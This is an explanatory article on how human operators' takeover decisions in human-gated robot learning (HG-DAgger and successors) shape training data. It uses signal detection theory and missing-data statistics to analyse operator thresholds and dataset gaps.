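# How operators' risk judgment selects the data robots learn from

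## How does an operator's takeover become training data?

Human-gated learning is a way of training robots in which a person, the operator, watches a robot work, takes control when something looks wrong, and hands control back once the trouble has passed. Taking control is called a takeover. The operator's actions from then until the robot has control again are called a correction, and they become an example for the robot to copy. Research groups have used the method to train cars to weave between obstacles and robot arms to fold laundry, assemble boxes and restock shelves. Because only the operator decides when to take over, the operator's sense of danger determines which situations the robot gets corrections for.

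The method grew out of imitation learning, and it is easiest to understand as a repair to a fault there.

### Learning from demonstrations

A robot acts according to a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes (camera images, the positions of its joints) to what it does next. In behavioural cloning, the basic form of learning a policy by imitation, people perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while software records each observation and the action the person chose. Training then adjusts a neural network until it predicts the person's action from the observation.

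A robot arm might learn to carry a cup of coffee across a table from demonstrations in which a person always kept the cup well away from the edge. The trained policy copies this almost perfectly, but at some point a small error puts the cup two centimetres nearer the edge than it was in any demonstration. The camera now shows a scene that isn't in the training data, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the cup drifts further.

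Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose a policy π makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the demonstrations visit, and the task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Write J for the expected total cost and π* for the person's own way of doing the task. Then

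J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length, and in some problems it does. For a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, the upper bound on the extra cost is 10. If errors did not lead to further errors, it would be 0.1.

Later theory found a worse problem for robots: *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as a robot's movements are, the error can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look harmless. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. Demonstrations that cover the possible states widely enough avoid the problem, and in the paper's experiments, having the policy commit to short sequences of actions ("chunks") instead of one action at a time also helped. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements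 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a better learning procedure alone will not remove the exponential growth, so the remaining options are changing how the robot executes its actions and what data people collect.

In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, the policy controls the robot and an expert supplies the right action for every state the policy visits. The algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the process. The dataset now includes states where the cup is near the edge, because the policy took it there. The extra cost falls to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert chooses every action afterwards. The improvement therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. A cup near the edge takes a few steps to bring back, so u stays small.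 If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can grow with T and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

DAgger works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person. In its pure form, the person has to continuously give the right steering angle for a car that does not respond to their steering. Other versions switch control between the person and the policy at random, many times a minute or faster, which feels like lag in the controls and makes the person overcorrect. DAgger also lets a half-trained policy drive a real machine.

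### One round of human-gated learning

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide when control switches between human and robot ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). They reasoned that people give better examples when they have uninterrupted control, because they can feel how the machine responds.

In the cup example, the arm starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations, and the operator watches with a hand on the controls. For most of the trip the operator does nothing, and this produces no new training examples. When the cup drifts towards the edge, the operator decides at some point that it has gone far enough, takes control, and steers it back to the middle of the table. Software records what the robot observed and what the operator did throughout the correction. The operator then releases the controls and the policy resumes. After a number of such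 trips, the corrections are added to the original demonstrations and the policy is retrained on all the data. The next round begins with the retrained policy, which should need fewer corrections.

Kelly and colleagues' experiments used a driving task. The operator took over by turning a steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. Training began with 10,000 recorded actions from ordinary demonstrations. Four further rounds each added 2,000 from corrections, and a fifth added fewer because the policy by then rarely needed correcting. In simulation, the resulting policy left the road and hit obstacles less often than the policies it was compared with.

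The formulas are short. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings. The permitted set P contains the states that are safe "as judged by the human expert". The gate g marks who is in control:

g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and g(x) = 0 if x is inside P

When g(x) = 0 the policy acts, and when g(x) = 1 the operator does. Now write o(x) for what the robot observes in state x, and a(x) for the action the operator takes there. The data from one round is

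D = { (o(x), a(x)) : the robot visited x in this round, and g(x) = 1 }

A state therefore enters D only if the robot reaches it and the operator considers it unsafe. States that the robot visits without worrying the operator are left out of D, whether the operator judged them correctly or was looking elsewhere.

The notation also separates x from o(x), because the operator usually knows more than the robot observes. An operator might pull the cup back because they hear someone come through the door behind the camera. The dataset would pair that action with an image of a cup in a good position.

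P exists only in the operator's head, so all the algorithm gets from it is a record of when the operator turned the wheel or pressed the button. Kelly and colleagues estimate a boundary afterwards from how uncertain the policy was at each takeover, but the operator chose those moments too. The formula also treats P as one fixed set and the gate as instantaneous. But P may differ between operators, and people need time to react, so the correction begins somewhat later than the formula implies.

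The operator also judges when to return control to the policy. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which automates this handover, notes that a manual one depends on the operator's judgment and button timing, so the recording can continue into states that the policy already handles.

Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that the method does not suit domains "where the human expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". This is a larger restriction than its place in a footnote suggests, because the operator must both recognise the danger and react in time. An operator can do both when a cup creeps towards an edge, but may be able to do neither when a cup slips out of a wet gripper.

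### The method in current use

Robot makers still train this way. *SOP* (2026), from the company AgiBot, describes a system that runs HG-DAgger on ten two-armed robots at once. Operators take over when a robot fails or the situation looks uncertain. The robots upload their runs to a server, which continually retrains one shared policy and sends back the new version, typically within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, the policy succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of trials in grocery restocking, laundry folding and box assembly.

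AgiBot's team also compared this kind of practice with collecting more demonstrations. When the team started from a weaker policy, 80 extra hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of practice with takeovers raised it from 57.1 to 80 per cent. The two amounts of time are not quite comparable, because the three hours appear to be elapsed time, probably with several robots working in parallel. The system also stores the robots' uncorrected runs, which the 2018 formula would leave out, in its shared data, so the corrections may not account for the whole gain.

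Other recent projects use the same arrangement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) starts with a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger, and its 96 robots then learn from their own successes. In *ALOE* (2026), a person monitors the robot and takes over when it is about to do something unsafe, such as dropping or damaging a phone. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, has a separate entry on the practice and says it covers difficult states better with less human effort.

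### Three uses of a takeover

A takeover gives the learning algorithm a correction and marks a moment when the operator thought the robot was doing badly. Algorithms may imitate the correction, down-weight what the policy did just before it, penalise the action that prompted it, or combine these methods. In the cup example, imitation trains the arm to pull back from the edge, down-weighting keeps it from copying its own drift towards the edge, and a penalty trains it to avoid moving there. Down-weighting and penalties need a record that separates the policy's actions from the operator's and preserves the state that triggered the takeover, a requirement that *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, sets out.

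HG-DAgger learns only by imitation. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, points out that such methods typically assume the operator's corrections are optimal. Even when the corrections are good, a policy that learns only from them can become very good at recovering from trouble and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues identified this problem early, in *Learning from Interventions*.

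Their alternative, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the stretches in which the operator did nothing. They assume that the operator has in mind a region G of "good enough" combinations of state and action, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. The algorithm learns a score Q for each combination, with high scores meaning bad, and sorts each run into three parts:

- The early part of the robot's own driving counts as good enough, since the operator let it pass. Its scores should lie below a fixed limit B.
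- The last steps before the takeover count as bad, and their scores should lie above B.
- In the correction, the operator's action should score lower than every alternative action in the same state.

Dropping the first two requirements turns the method back into HG-DAgger.

Spencer and colleagues compared the two methods on a one-tenth-scale robot car that had to learn a sharp right turn. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car planned 15 steps ahead. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving sooner, with 223 recorded operator actions against 311, but its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier and the car weaved. They attribute the abrupt driving to its training data, which consisted largely of abrupt rescues. Behavioural cloning never learned the turn in the rounds it was given. The experiment covered only one manoeuvre, with an operator told to be as consistent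 as possible, so the exact figures matter less than the weaving.

In simulation, the researchers could also vary how readily a programmed operator took over, and an intermediate setting worked best. An operator who took over too readily kept the car out of the varied situations it needed to learn from, and had to supply more actions for the same result. One who was too reluctant to take over gave the car almost nothing to learn from.

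*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system for robot arms that is the clearest case of down-weighting. Sirius sorts its data into demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, corrections, and the robot actions just before a takeover. It weights corrections so that they make up half of the effective training data, however few there are. If they are a tenth of the recordings, each one counts five times. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get a weight of zero. Liu and colleagues chose 15 because their operator took about two seconds to react, which is roughly how long the robot takes to perform 15 actions. When they treated those actions as ordinary robot data instead, the policy did worse. A weight of zero stops the policy from copying those actions but doesn't give it better ones to copy. Each task had only one operator, and Liu and colleagues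 caution that the results may reflect that person's skills and "level of risk tolerance".

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest in using the takeover itself. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes right before a collision. Imitation would teach the car to do the same, when it would do better to avoid getting into that position. In the paper's experiments, the method did on average two to three times better than the best variants of DAgger, and the advantage was larger when the operator's corrections were poor.

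So the operator no longer has to be skilled at the task, but does have to take over at the right times. Luo and colleagues assume that takeovers are more likely when the policy acts badly. Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty for a takeover back to the steps that led to it, which would teach the arm to keep the cup away from the edge. If the operator sees the cup pass close to the edge and doesn't take over, every step of that trip gets a reward of 0, the same as a trip down the middle of the table.

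## What prompts an operator to take over?

An operator who watches a cup pass close to the table's edge and does nothing may have misjudged the distance, judged it correctly and felt comfortable with it, or expected the cup to fall and not minded because it was empty. The recording looks the same in all three cases, but a better camera view would help only in the first.

Signal detection theory helps separate these explanations. It describes a person's yes-or-no judgments using sensitivity (how well the person tells dangerous situations from harmless ones) and a threshold (how dangerous a situation has to look before the person acts). The threshold depends partly on how bad the person thinks it would be to miss a danger or to act needlessly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

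### Sensitivity and the takeover threshold

At any moment the operator has an impression of how dangerous the situation looks. The theory treats this impression as a number, m. Dangerous situations produce higher values of m on average than harmless ones, but the impression is noisy and the two ranges overlap. The standard version assumes that both follow bell curves with the same spread σ. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages μ of the two curves:

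d′ = (μ_dangerous − μ_harmless) / σ

The operator takes over when m exceeds a threshold c, which the theory calls the criterion. c is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages, which is set to zero. An operator with a negative c takes over on weak signs of danger, while one with a positive c waits for strong signs.

Nobody can observe m directly, but d′ and c follow from two proportions. H is the share of dangerous situations in which the operator takes over, and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formulas:

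d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Two operators can be equally good at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones but differ in how strong the signs of danger must be before they take over. For example, if operators A and B both have a sensitivity of 1.5 and A has a criterion of −0.5, A takes over in 89 per cent of dangerous situations and 40 per cent of harmless ones. If B has a criterion of +0.5, B needs stronger signs of danger and takes over in 60 per cent of dangerous situations and 11 per cent of harmless ones.

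Operator C has a sensitivity of only 0.5 and a criterion of zero, and takes over in 60 per cent of dangerous situations and 40 per cent of harmless ones. If one situation in 20 is dangerous, A takes over in 43 per cent of all situations, C in 41 per cent and B in 13 per cent. A and C look equally cautious by these totals, although A catches 89 per cent of the dangers and C only 60 per cent. B catches the same share of dangers as C with less than a third as many takeovers.

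Researchers cannot tell A from C using only a log of takeovers. To calculate H and F, they need to know which situations were dangerous, but once the operator has taken over, nobody sees what the robot would have done. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same state and let the policy continue, but on a real robot they usually have to rely on somebody's later judgment.

Sensitivity also depends on what the operator can see. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are visible in time and the person can interpret them. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the cup, d′ falls for everyone watching through that camera.

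The theory was designed for separate judgments, such as whether a tone was present in a burst of noise. A robot's run is continuous, so operators with different thresholds will often take over at different times. If the cup drifts slowly towards the edge, A and B may both take over, B later than A.

### How costs and rarity move the threshold

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, work out the average payoff of any threshold from how often danger occurs and what each outcome is worth. Their formula can be rewritten in terms of costs. Let p be the share of situations that are dangerous, K_miss the cost of failing to take over when it was necessary, and K_needless the cost of taking over when it was not, each compared with the right response. Then

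average cost = p × (1 − H) × K_miss + (1 − p) × F × K_needless

Raising the threshold a little avoids some needless takeovers and adds some misses. At the best threshold, the savings and the added costs are equal. This gives

β_opt = [(1 − p) / p] × [K_needless / K_miss]

c_opt = ln(β_opt) / d′

β_opt is a ratio of likelihoods. If it equals 3, the operator should take over only when the impression is at least three times as likely in a dangerous situation as in a harmless one. The table applies the formulas to an operator with a sensitivity of 1.5.

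| Share of situations that are dangerous | Cost of a miss relative to a needless takeover | Best criterion | Takeovers in dangerous situations | Takeovers in harmless situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | equal | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 in 20 | equal | 1.96 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 10 times | 0.43 | 63% | 12% |
| 1 in 20 | 100 times | −1.11 | 97% | 64% |

When danger is rare, most situations that alarm an operator are harmless. If missing a danger is only as bad as taking over needlessly, the best policy is therefore to leave the robot in control in almost nine in ten dangerous situations. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless takeover, the same operator should take over in most harmless situations too.

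An operator's threshold depends both on how bad they think a miss is compared with a needless takeover and on how common they think danger is, so the threshold alone can't establish either belief. If one situation in 20 is dangerous, A's threshold is best for someone who thinks a miss is about 40 times as bad as a needless takeover, and B's is best for someone who thinks it is about nine times as bad. But B may agree with A about how bad a miss is and believe that only about one situation in 86 is dangerous. In that case, telling B how expensive the robot's gripper is would not change B's threshold, but showing B how often the robot fails might.

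The formula describes an ideal operator, but people in experiments usually move their thresholds in the right direction and not far enough. Locke and Robinson reanalysed a task in which participants earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as for a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, but participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13 and those with symptoms averaged 0.05, so both groups favoured the high tone too little. People also respond too weakly to how common something is. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, the ideal β was 3, but participants averaged 1.34 when they learned by responding and 1.15 when they learned by observing, although β rose with practice.

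If robot operators behave the same way, they will raise their thresholds too little when danger is rare and lower them too little when misses have serious consequences. An operator whose threshold stays too close to zero takes over too often in the table's second row and not often enough in the last row.

Lynn and colleagues suggest another reason why people with the same information might choose different thresholds. The harm from a mistake often varies. A dropped cup, for example, might leave a stain or ruin a laptop. Someone who dislikes uncertain losses may therefore take over earlier than someone who cares only about the average loss. Lynn and colleagues derive this from a model but did not test whether it explains differences between people.

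### Do takeovers follow danger or lack of progress?

So far, m has stood for apparent danger, which also triggers takeovers in HG-DAgger. RLIF instead links takeovers to poor actions by the robot. MILE, another learning method, models takeovers by comparing what the operator would do with what the operator expects the robot to do.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked such assumptions against people's behaviour before designing their own learning algorithm. Eight participants with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks while the arm was still learning, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. Participants watched two camera views and took over with a hand-held controller.

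To measure how well the robot was doing, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task until it performed well, along with a value function V that estimates how close the robot is to success from a given state x. V is near 1 just before success and, with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, falls by about 1 per cent for each further step the robot needs.

The robot's recent progress, measured as the change in V over the last k steps, was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task. In the plotted example runs, takeovers came after V had levelled off or dropped. The robot's actions just before takeovers scored about the same as usual against the best available action, which suggests that people were not reacting to a single bad action.

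Depending on the participant, the human's correction had a higher value than the robot's action in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases. This also fits poorly with the idea that people simply replace bad actions with better ones.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simple model of when people take over:

- If V(x_t) − V(x_{t−k}) < δ, the operator takes over with probability p₁.
- Otherwise, the operator takes over with probability p₂.

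The two probabilities allow for some randomness in people's behaviour. The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose one setting for all participants and tasks. The best fit had k = 9, δ = −0.158 and p₁ of about 0.6.

They then compared the model's predictions with people's takeovers. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

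| Model of the operator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Poor current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

Recent progress is clearly the better predictor, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. Signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison because it separates how well a model discriminates from how readily it predicts a takeover. If the random model's score equals the true rate of takeovers, the progress model has a d′ of about 0.9 and the poor-action model about 0.3. Both are well below the 1.5 given to operators A and B.

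A second result supports the progress model. The researchers ranked six learning algorithms by how well they performed with four real participants on two tasks, then repeated the ranking with simulated operators. Of the three models, only the progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly. This makes it useful for testing algorithms without recruiting people, but a model can rank six algorithms correctly and still be wrong about why people take over.

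### How far the progress finding goes

Participants in the Q-OIL study took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which makes the finding that they took over after poor progress less surprising. They might have reacted to other things if the researchers had asked them to prevent damage.

The study also took place in simulation, where nothing could be damaged and knocking over an object only lost the operator a little time. K_miss was low and about the same everywhere, so the study could not show how people respond when some failures are much worse than others. V has a similar limitation. It measures only success at the task, so two routes that take equally long have the same value even if one passes over a laptop.

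"Stalled" is also a loose description of the best-fitting rule, which responds to setbacks. A robot that stands still for nine steps makes zero progress, which is above the limit of −0.158, so the fitted model does not count this as a stall. To cross the limit, V has to fall sharply within nine steps, for example from 0.60 to 0.44. With a discount factor of 0.99, that fall puts the robot about 30 steps further from success. The robot could cause this by dropping an object, but not by hesitating over it. The search included positive values of δ, which would have counted slow progress as a reason to take over, but none fitted as well. Some people may well respond to stalls, since the example runs include takeovers after plateaus, but the model's predictive success comes from detecting setbacks.

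Slow reactions could produce the same pattern. Suppose an operator decides to take over because of one bad action but needs about two seconds to do it, like the operator in the Sirius experiments. By then V has fallen, and the robot has moved on to other actions that may be no worse than usual. The record would show poor recent progress and an ordinary current action, even though a single bad action triggered the takeover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) extends HG-DAgger to handle late takeovers, with an explicit threshold for when the operator steps in. Teegavarapu and colleagues used the action at the moment of takeover in their comparison. Researchers could instead score the robot's actions from shortly before each takeover to separate delay from a response to poor progress.

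The precision and recall figures may also be somewhat too high. The paper calls both the data used to tune k and δ and the data used to compute these figures "held-out", and does not make clear whether they are different data.

### What people notice in a robot's motion

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used a real robot arm and many more people. Each of the 120 participants watched the arm pick up blocks and put them into holes of matching shape and colour, 64 times in an hour. They could take hold of the arm and move it at any time. The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

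Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the arm followed planned paths, some of which ended slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and everyone received the full bonus. Because participants believed a missed error could cost them money, they had more reason to care than they would in a simulation, but they were still protecting the task rather than preventing an accident.

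The researchers described each path by seven features, including how directly the arm was heading for the right hole, how smoothly it moved, how early its motion revealed where it was going, how far it was from the goal, and how efficient its path was. They trained a neural network to predict from these features whether and when a person would correct the robot. It consistently did better than a network given only path efficiency, the usual basis for models of corrections.

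Wang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time and compared predictions on four datasets, which differed in how late a correction could come. Removing path efficiency made predictions worse in three of the datasets, and heading mattered in two. Removing the distance to the goal made predictions better in three. They conclude that people pay less attention to how far the robot still has to go than to whether it moves as they expect.

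This agrees with the Q-OIL study more than it might seem to. Progress is the change in distance to the goal, not the distance itself. The efficiency feature measures how much of each movement is wasted, so it penalises the arm for moving away from the goal but gives the same score to an arm that stands still as to one that heads straight there. In both studies, then, the measure that helped to predict takeovers responds to movement in the wrong direction but not to a pause.

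Like Teegavarapu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues conclude that takeovers depend on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current state. Wang and colleagues have weaker evidence, because both of their networks received the whole path. Comparing the two networks shows the value of extra features but gives little evidence about the value of history. If the conclusion is right, the gate g(x) from HG-DAgger is too simple, because an operator might correct a state after a string of errors but leave the same state alone after a smooth approach.

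The group's earlier analysis of these participants found that people tended to take over earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent. This runs against the formula for the best threshold, because a more competent robot fails less often, so an ideal operator should be slower to take over. Perhaps people expect more of a competent robot, so small departures from what they expect stand out.

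### Theories of risk in driving

Two theories of driving explain how drivers behave by the risk they feel. In Näätänen and Summala's zero-risk theory, drivers feel no risk most of the time because they keep safety margins, such as a gap to the car in front. When a margin becomes too small, the feeling of risk crosses a threshold and the driver reacts. Wilde's risk homeostasis theory holds that drivers slow down when they perceive more risk than they accept, and may speed up when they perceive less.

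The driver's risk field is a more recent model that expresses perceived risk as a number. For each place i around the car, it multiplies the driver's sense of how likely the car is to end up there, q_i, by the cost of being there, K_i. Perceived risk is the sum:

R = Σ q_i × K_i

The driver brakes or steers to keep R below a threshold. A driver may fail to react because q_i is too low, K_i is too low, or the threshold is high. These parts correspond loosely to those of signal detection theory.

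These theories describe drivers, who control the car themselves, whereas an operator only watches until taking over. Still, their predictions about takeovers differ from the progress model's. If the arm carries the cup quickly towards its destination but one centimetre from the table's edge, progress is excellent and the safety margin is tiny, so only the risk theories predict a takeover. If the arm puts the cup down in the middle of the table and backs away, progress is poor but nothing is in danger, so only the progress model predicts one. If the cup wobbles in the same way above a bare table and above a laptop, the progress model predicts the same behaviour in both cases, while the risk field predicts that the operator will take over sooner above the laptop.

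Neither Teegavarapu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied how serious a failure would be while keeping the robot's motion the same, so their results cannot show which of these accounts is correct. Operators may well react to both danger and poor progress. If so, a dataset would contain both kinds of takeover, and the record of when operators took control would not be enough to tell them apart.

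## Which states are corrected, and which never enter the dataset?

A takeover starts a correction and stops whatever the robot was about to do. If the operator pulls a cup back when it is five centimetres from the table's edge, the dataset gains a correction that starts at five centimetres, and nobody finds out whether the cup would have reached one centimetre. An operator's early decisions in a run therefore limit which states they can correct later.

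### Three conditions for a correction

For a correction to start in a given state, the policy has to take the robot there, the operator must not have taken over on the way, and the operator has to take over once the robot arrives. Suppose a robot drifts through levels of increasing danger. Let r_k be the share of runs that would reach level k if nobody took over, and t_k the takeover probability at level k. The share of runs in which a correction starts at level k is then

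s_k = r_k × (1 − t_1) × (1 − t_2) × … × (1 − t_{k−1}) × t_k

So a state can lack corrections for three different reasons:

- The policy never goes there during training, and r_k is zero. An arm that only ever carries upright cups produces no corrections for a cup on its side, however attentive the operator is.
- The operator nearly always takes over earlier, and the robot hardly ever gets that far.
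- The robot gets there and the operator leaves it in control, so t_k is low. The operator may have thought the state harmless, missed the danger or reacted too slowly.

HG-DAgger's dataset contains only corrections, so a state missing from it may be one the operator left alone or one the robot never reached. *SOP* and Sirius also keep the robot's own actions, as did an earlier method in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). Their records show which states the operator left alone, but still omit states the robot never reached.

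Ordinary demonstrations do little to fill these gaps. According to *WALL-SS* (2026), a paper on models that predict the results of a robot's actions, people who record demonstrations usually start from a proper position, move almost ideally and keep the recording if they reach the goal.

### The same drifts under two operators

Suppose 1,000 drifts each pass through danger levels 1 to 4 and then end in failure unless someone takes over. The takeover probabilities in the table are invented, but they show how much the order of events matters.

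| Danger level | Cautious operator: drifts that get there | Takeover probability | Takeovers | Tolerant operator: drifts that get there | Takeover probability | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.60 | 480 | 980 | 0.10 | 98 |
| 3 | 320 | 0.90 | 288 | 882 | 0.40 | 353 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.95 | 30 | 529 | 0.80 | 423 |
| Failure | 2 | | | 106 | | |

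The cautious operator is more likely than the tolerant one to take over at level 4, but only 32 drifts get that far under the cautious operator. As a result, the cautious operator starts only 30 corrections at level 4, while the tolerant operator starts 423. These make up 3 per cent of the cautious operator's corrections and 47 per cent of the tolerant operator's.

Safe supervision keeps corrections that start from the worst states out of the dataset. The cautious operator prevents 104 failures that the tolerant one allows, but also gives up 393 level-4 corrections. Collecting those corrections from real drifts means accepting some failures, such as broken cups.

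A correction also covers the states the operator passes through after taking over. An operator who takes over at level 4 has to bring the cup back through levels 3, 2 and 1, and the software records all of it. If every correction goes back through all the milder levels, each level appears in the following number of corrections:

| Danger level | Cautious operator | Tolerant operator |
|---|---|---|
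| 1 | 998 | 894 |
| 2 | 798 | 874 |
| 3 | 318 | 776 |
| 4 | 30 | 423 |

By this count, the tolerant operator's dataset has more corrections at every level except level 1, where it has about a tenth fewer. But a state on the way back can differ from a state at the same level on the way out. For a robot arm that observes only the cup's position, the difference may not matter, since moving the cup inwards is right in both cases. But a car at level 2 on the way out points at the verge and has to turn back towards the road. On the way back it already points at the road, and the driver may be steering the other way to straighten up.

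In the simulations in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, policies learned less well overall from late takeovers than from prompt ones, because late takeovers are poorer examples of how to avoid errors.

Early takeovers are wasteful in a different way, because some of the operator's actions show the policy what it can already do. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how the timing of a takeover affects how much a policy improves from a fixed number of operator actions. If the takeover happens too late, the recording misses part of what the policy needs to learn. The paper's robot-gated system estimates the timing from the operator's first few actions. An operator who begins by undoing the robot's last movement probably took over too late. If the policy would have chosen much the same actions as the operator, the takeover was probably too early.

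These results fit the simulation by Spencer and colleagues in which an intermediate readiness to take over worked best. The tolerant operator's larger counts in the second table therefore do not prove that the dataset is better.

Engineers often filter the data again before training. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* reports that people who build robot datasets frequently discard failed and near-failed runs. In the human-gated stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the system stores only successful runs, and a further filter reduces the influence of hesitant or abrupt actions around the switch to human control. Both rules give the policy cleaner examples to copy. But the danger level of a correction is usually highest during its first actions, and a rescue that failed had probably started late. Rules like these are therefore likely to remove level-4 data first.

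The four-level model makes the takeover probability depend only on the danger level, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers follow recent setbacks. A cup that slides suddenly from level 1 to level 3 may prompt a takeover even if one that gets there slowly does not. The model also leaves out real drifts that end without help, in which case an early takeover prevents nothing.

### Data missing not at random

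Statisticians classify gaps in data by what caused them, using three categories that go back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) gives the definitions. Let v stand for all the values that belong to a case, v_O for the ones on record, and r for the pattern of which values are present and which are missing. Then

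missing completely at random: f(r | v) = f(r)

missing at random: f(r | v) = f(r | v_O)

Data are missing completely at random when the gaps have nothing to do with the data, as when a camera loses frames by chance. They are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values. All other missing data are missing not at random.

Each state x that the robot visits is a case, and its values are the observation o(x) and the operator's action a(x). HG-DAgger omits both values when x looks safe to the operator. Whether they are missing therefore depends on x itself, so the data are missing not at random.

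Keeping the robot's uncorrected runs helps, because o(x) is then recorded for every state the robot visited. The operator's actions would be missing at random if takeovers depended only on o(x), but operators also react to things the robot's camera does not capture. *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) points out that the missing values in Rubin's definition can include variables that are not in the dataset.

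Suppose the cup passes five centimetres from the edge 100 times, and in 10 of those passes someone is coming through the door behind the camera. The operator takes over in 9 of those 10 passes to make room for the person, and in 9 of the other 90. Half of the 18 corrections are therefore made for a person, although someone is there in only a tenth of the passes. The images are the same in all 18, so a policy trained on them gives the two kinds of correction equal weight. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would not change the proportion.

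Researchers cannot tell from the dataset alone whether data are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values. If they want to assume so, they have to justify it based on what the operator could see and how the operator worked.

### The selective labels problem

Courts, hospitals and lenders produce data with similar gaps. An American judge deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail has to predict whether the defendant would come back to court. The court finds out whether the prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this situation, in which a person's decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label, so the labelled cases are not a random sample.

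Doctors create the same problem when they decide whom to test. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) explains why matching patients on their records does not solve it. A doctor can see pain that nobody records, so two patients with identical records may have different risks if the doctor tested only one of them.

Of the 54,746 British women aged 45 or under in the researchers' dataset, 51 per cent had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3 per cent of those tested. To estimate the risk for the others, the researchers used an overall rate of 2 per cent from outside the dataset. The rate among the untested women then works out to about 1 per cent, a third of the rate among the tested.

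If the operator takes over, the dataset lacks what the robot would have done next, and if the operator lets the robot continue, it lacks what the operator would have done.

This limits which takeover rules engineers can check against old logs. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from his work for a company that made small loans. He could check an algorithm stricter than the loan officers, because the loans it would have refused had repayment records, but not a more lenient one, because the extra loans it would have approved were never made.

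The tolerant operator left 882 drifts alone at level 2, and engineers can use the log of what happened next to judge whether a takeover there would have been worthwhile. The cautious operator stopped 480 drifts at that level, so engineers cannot tell from that operator's log how many would have corrected themselves.

Research on judges also gives reason to doubt that cautious and tolerant people differ only in their thresholds. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient judges on similar cases. If strict judges differed only in jailing people at a lower risk threshold, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released.

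The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional jailings among the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, as ranked by an algorithm, but only a third came from that group. If robot operators are similar, a cautious operator's extra takeovers will include many harmless states and miss some dangerous ones, so real data will be less orderly than the four-level table.

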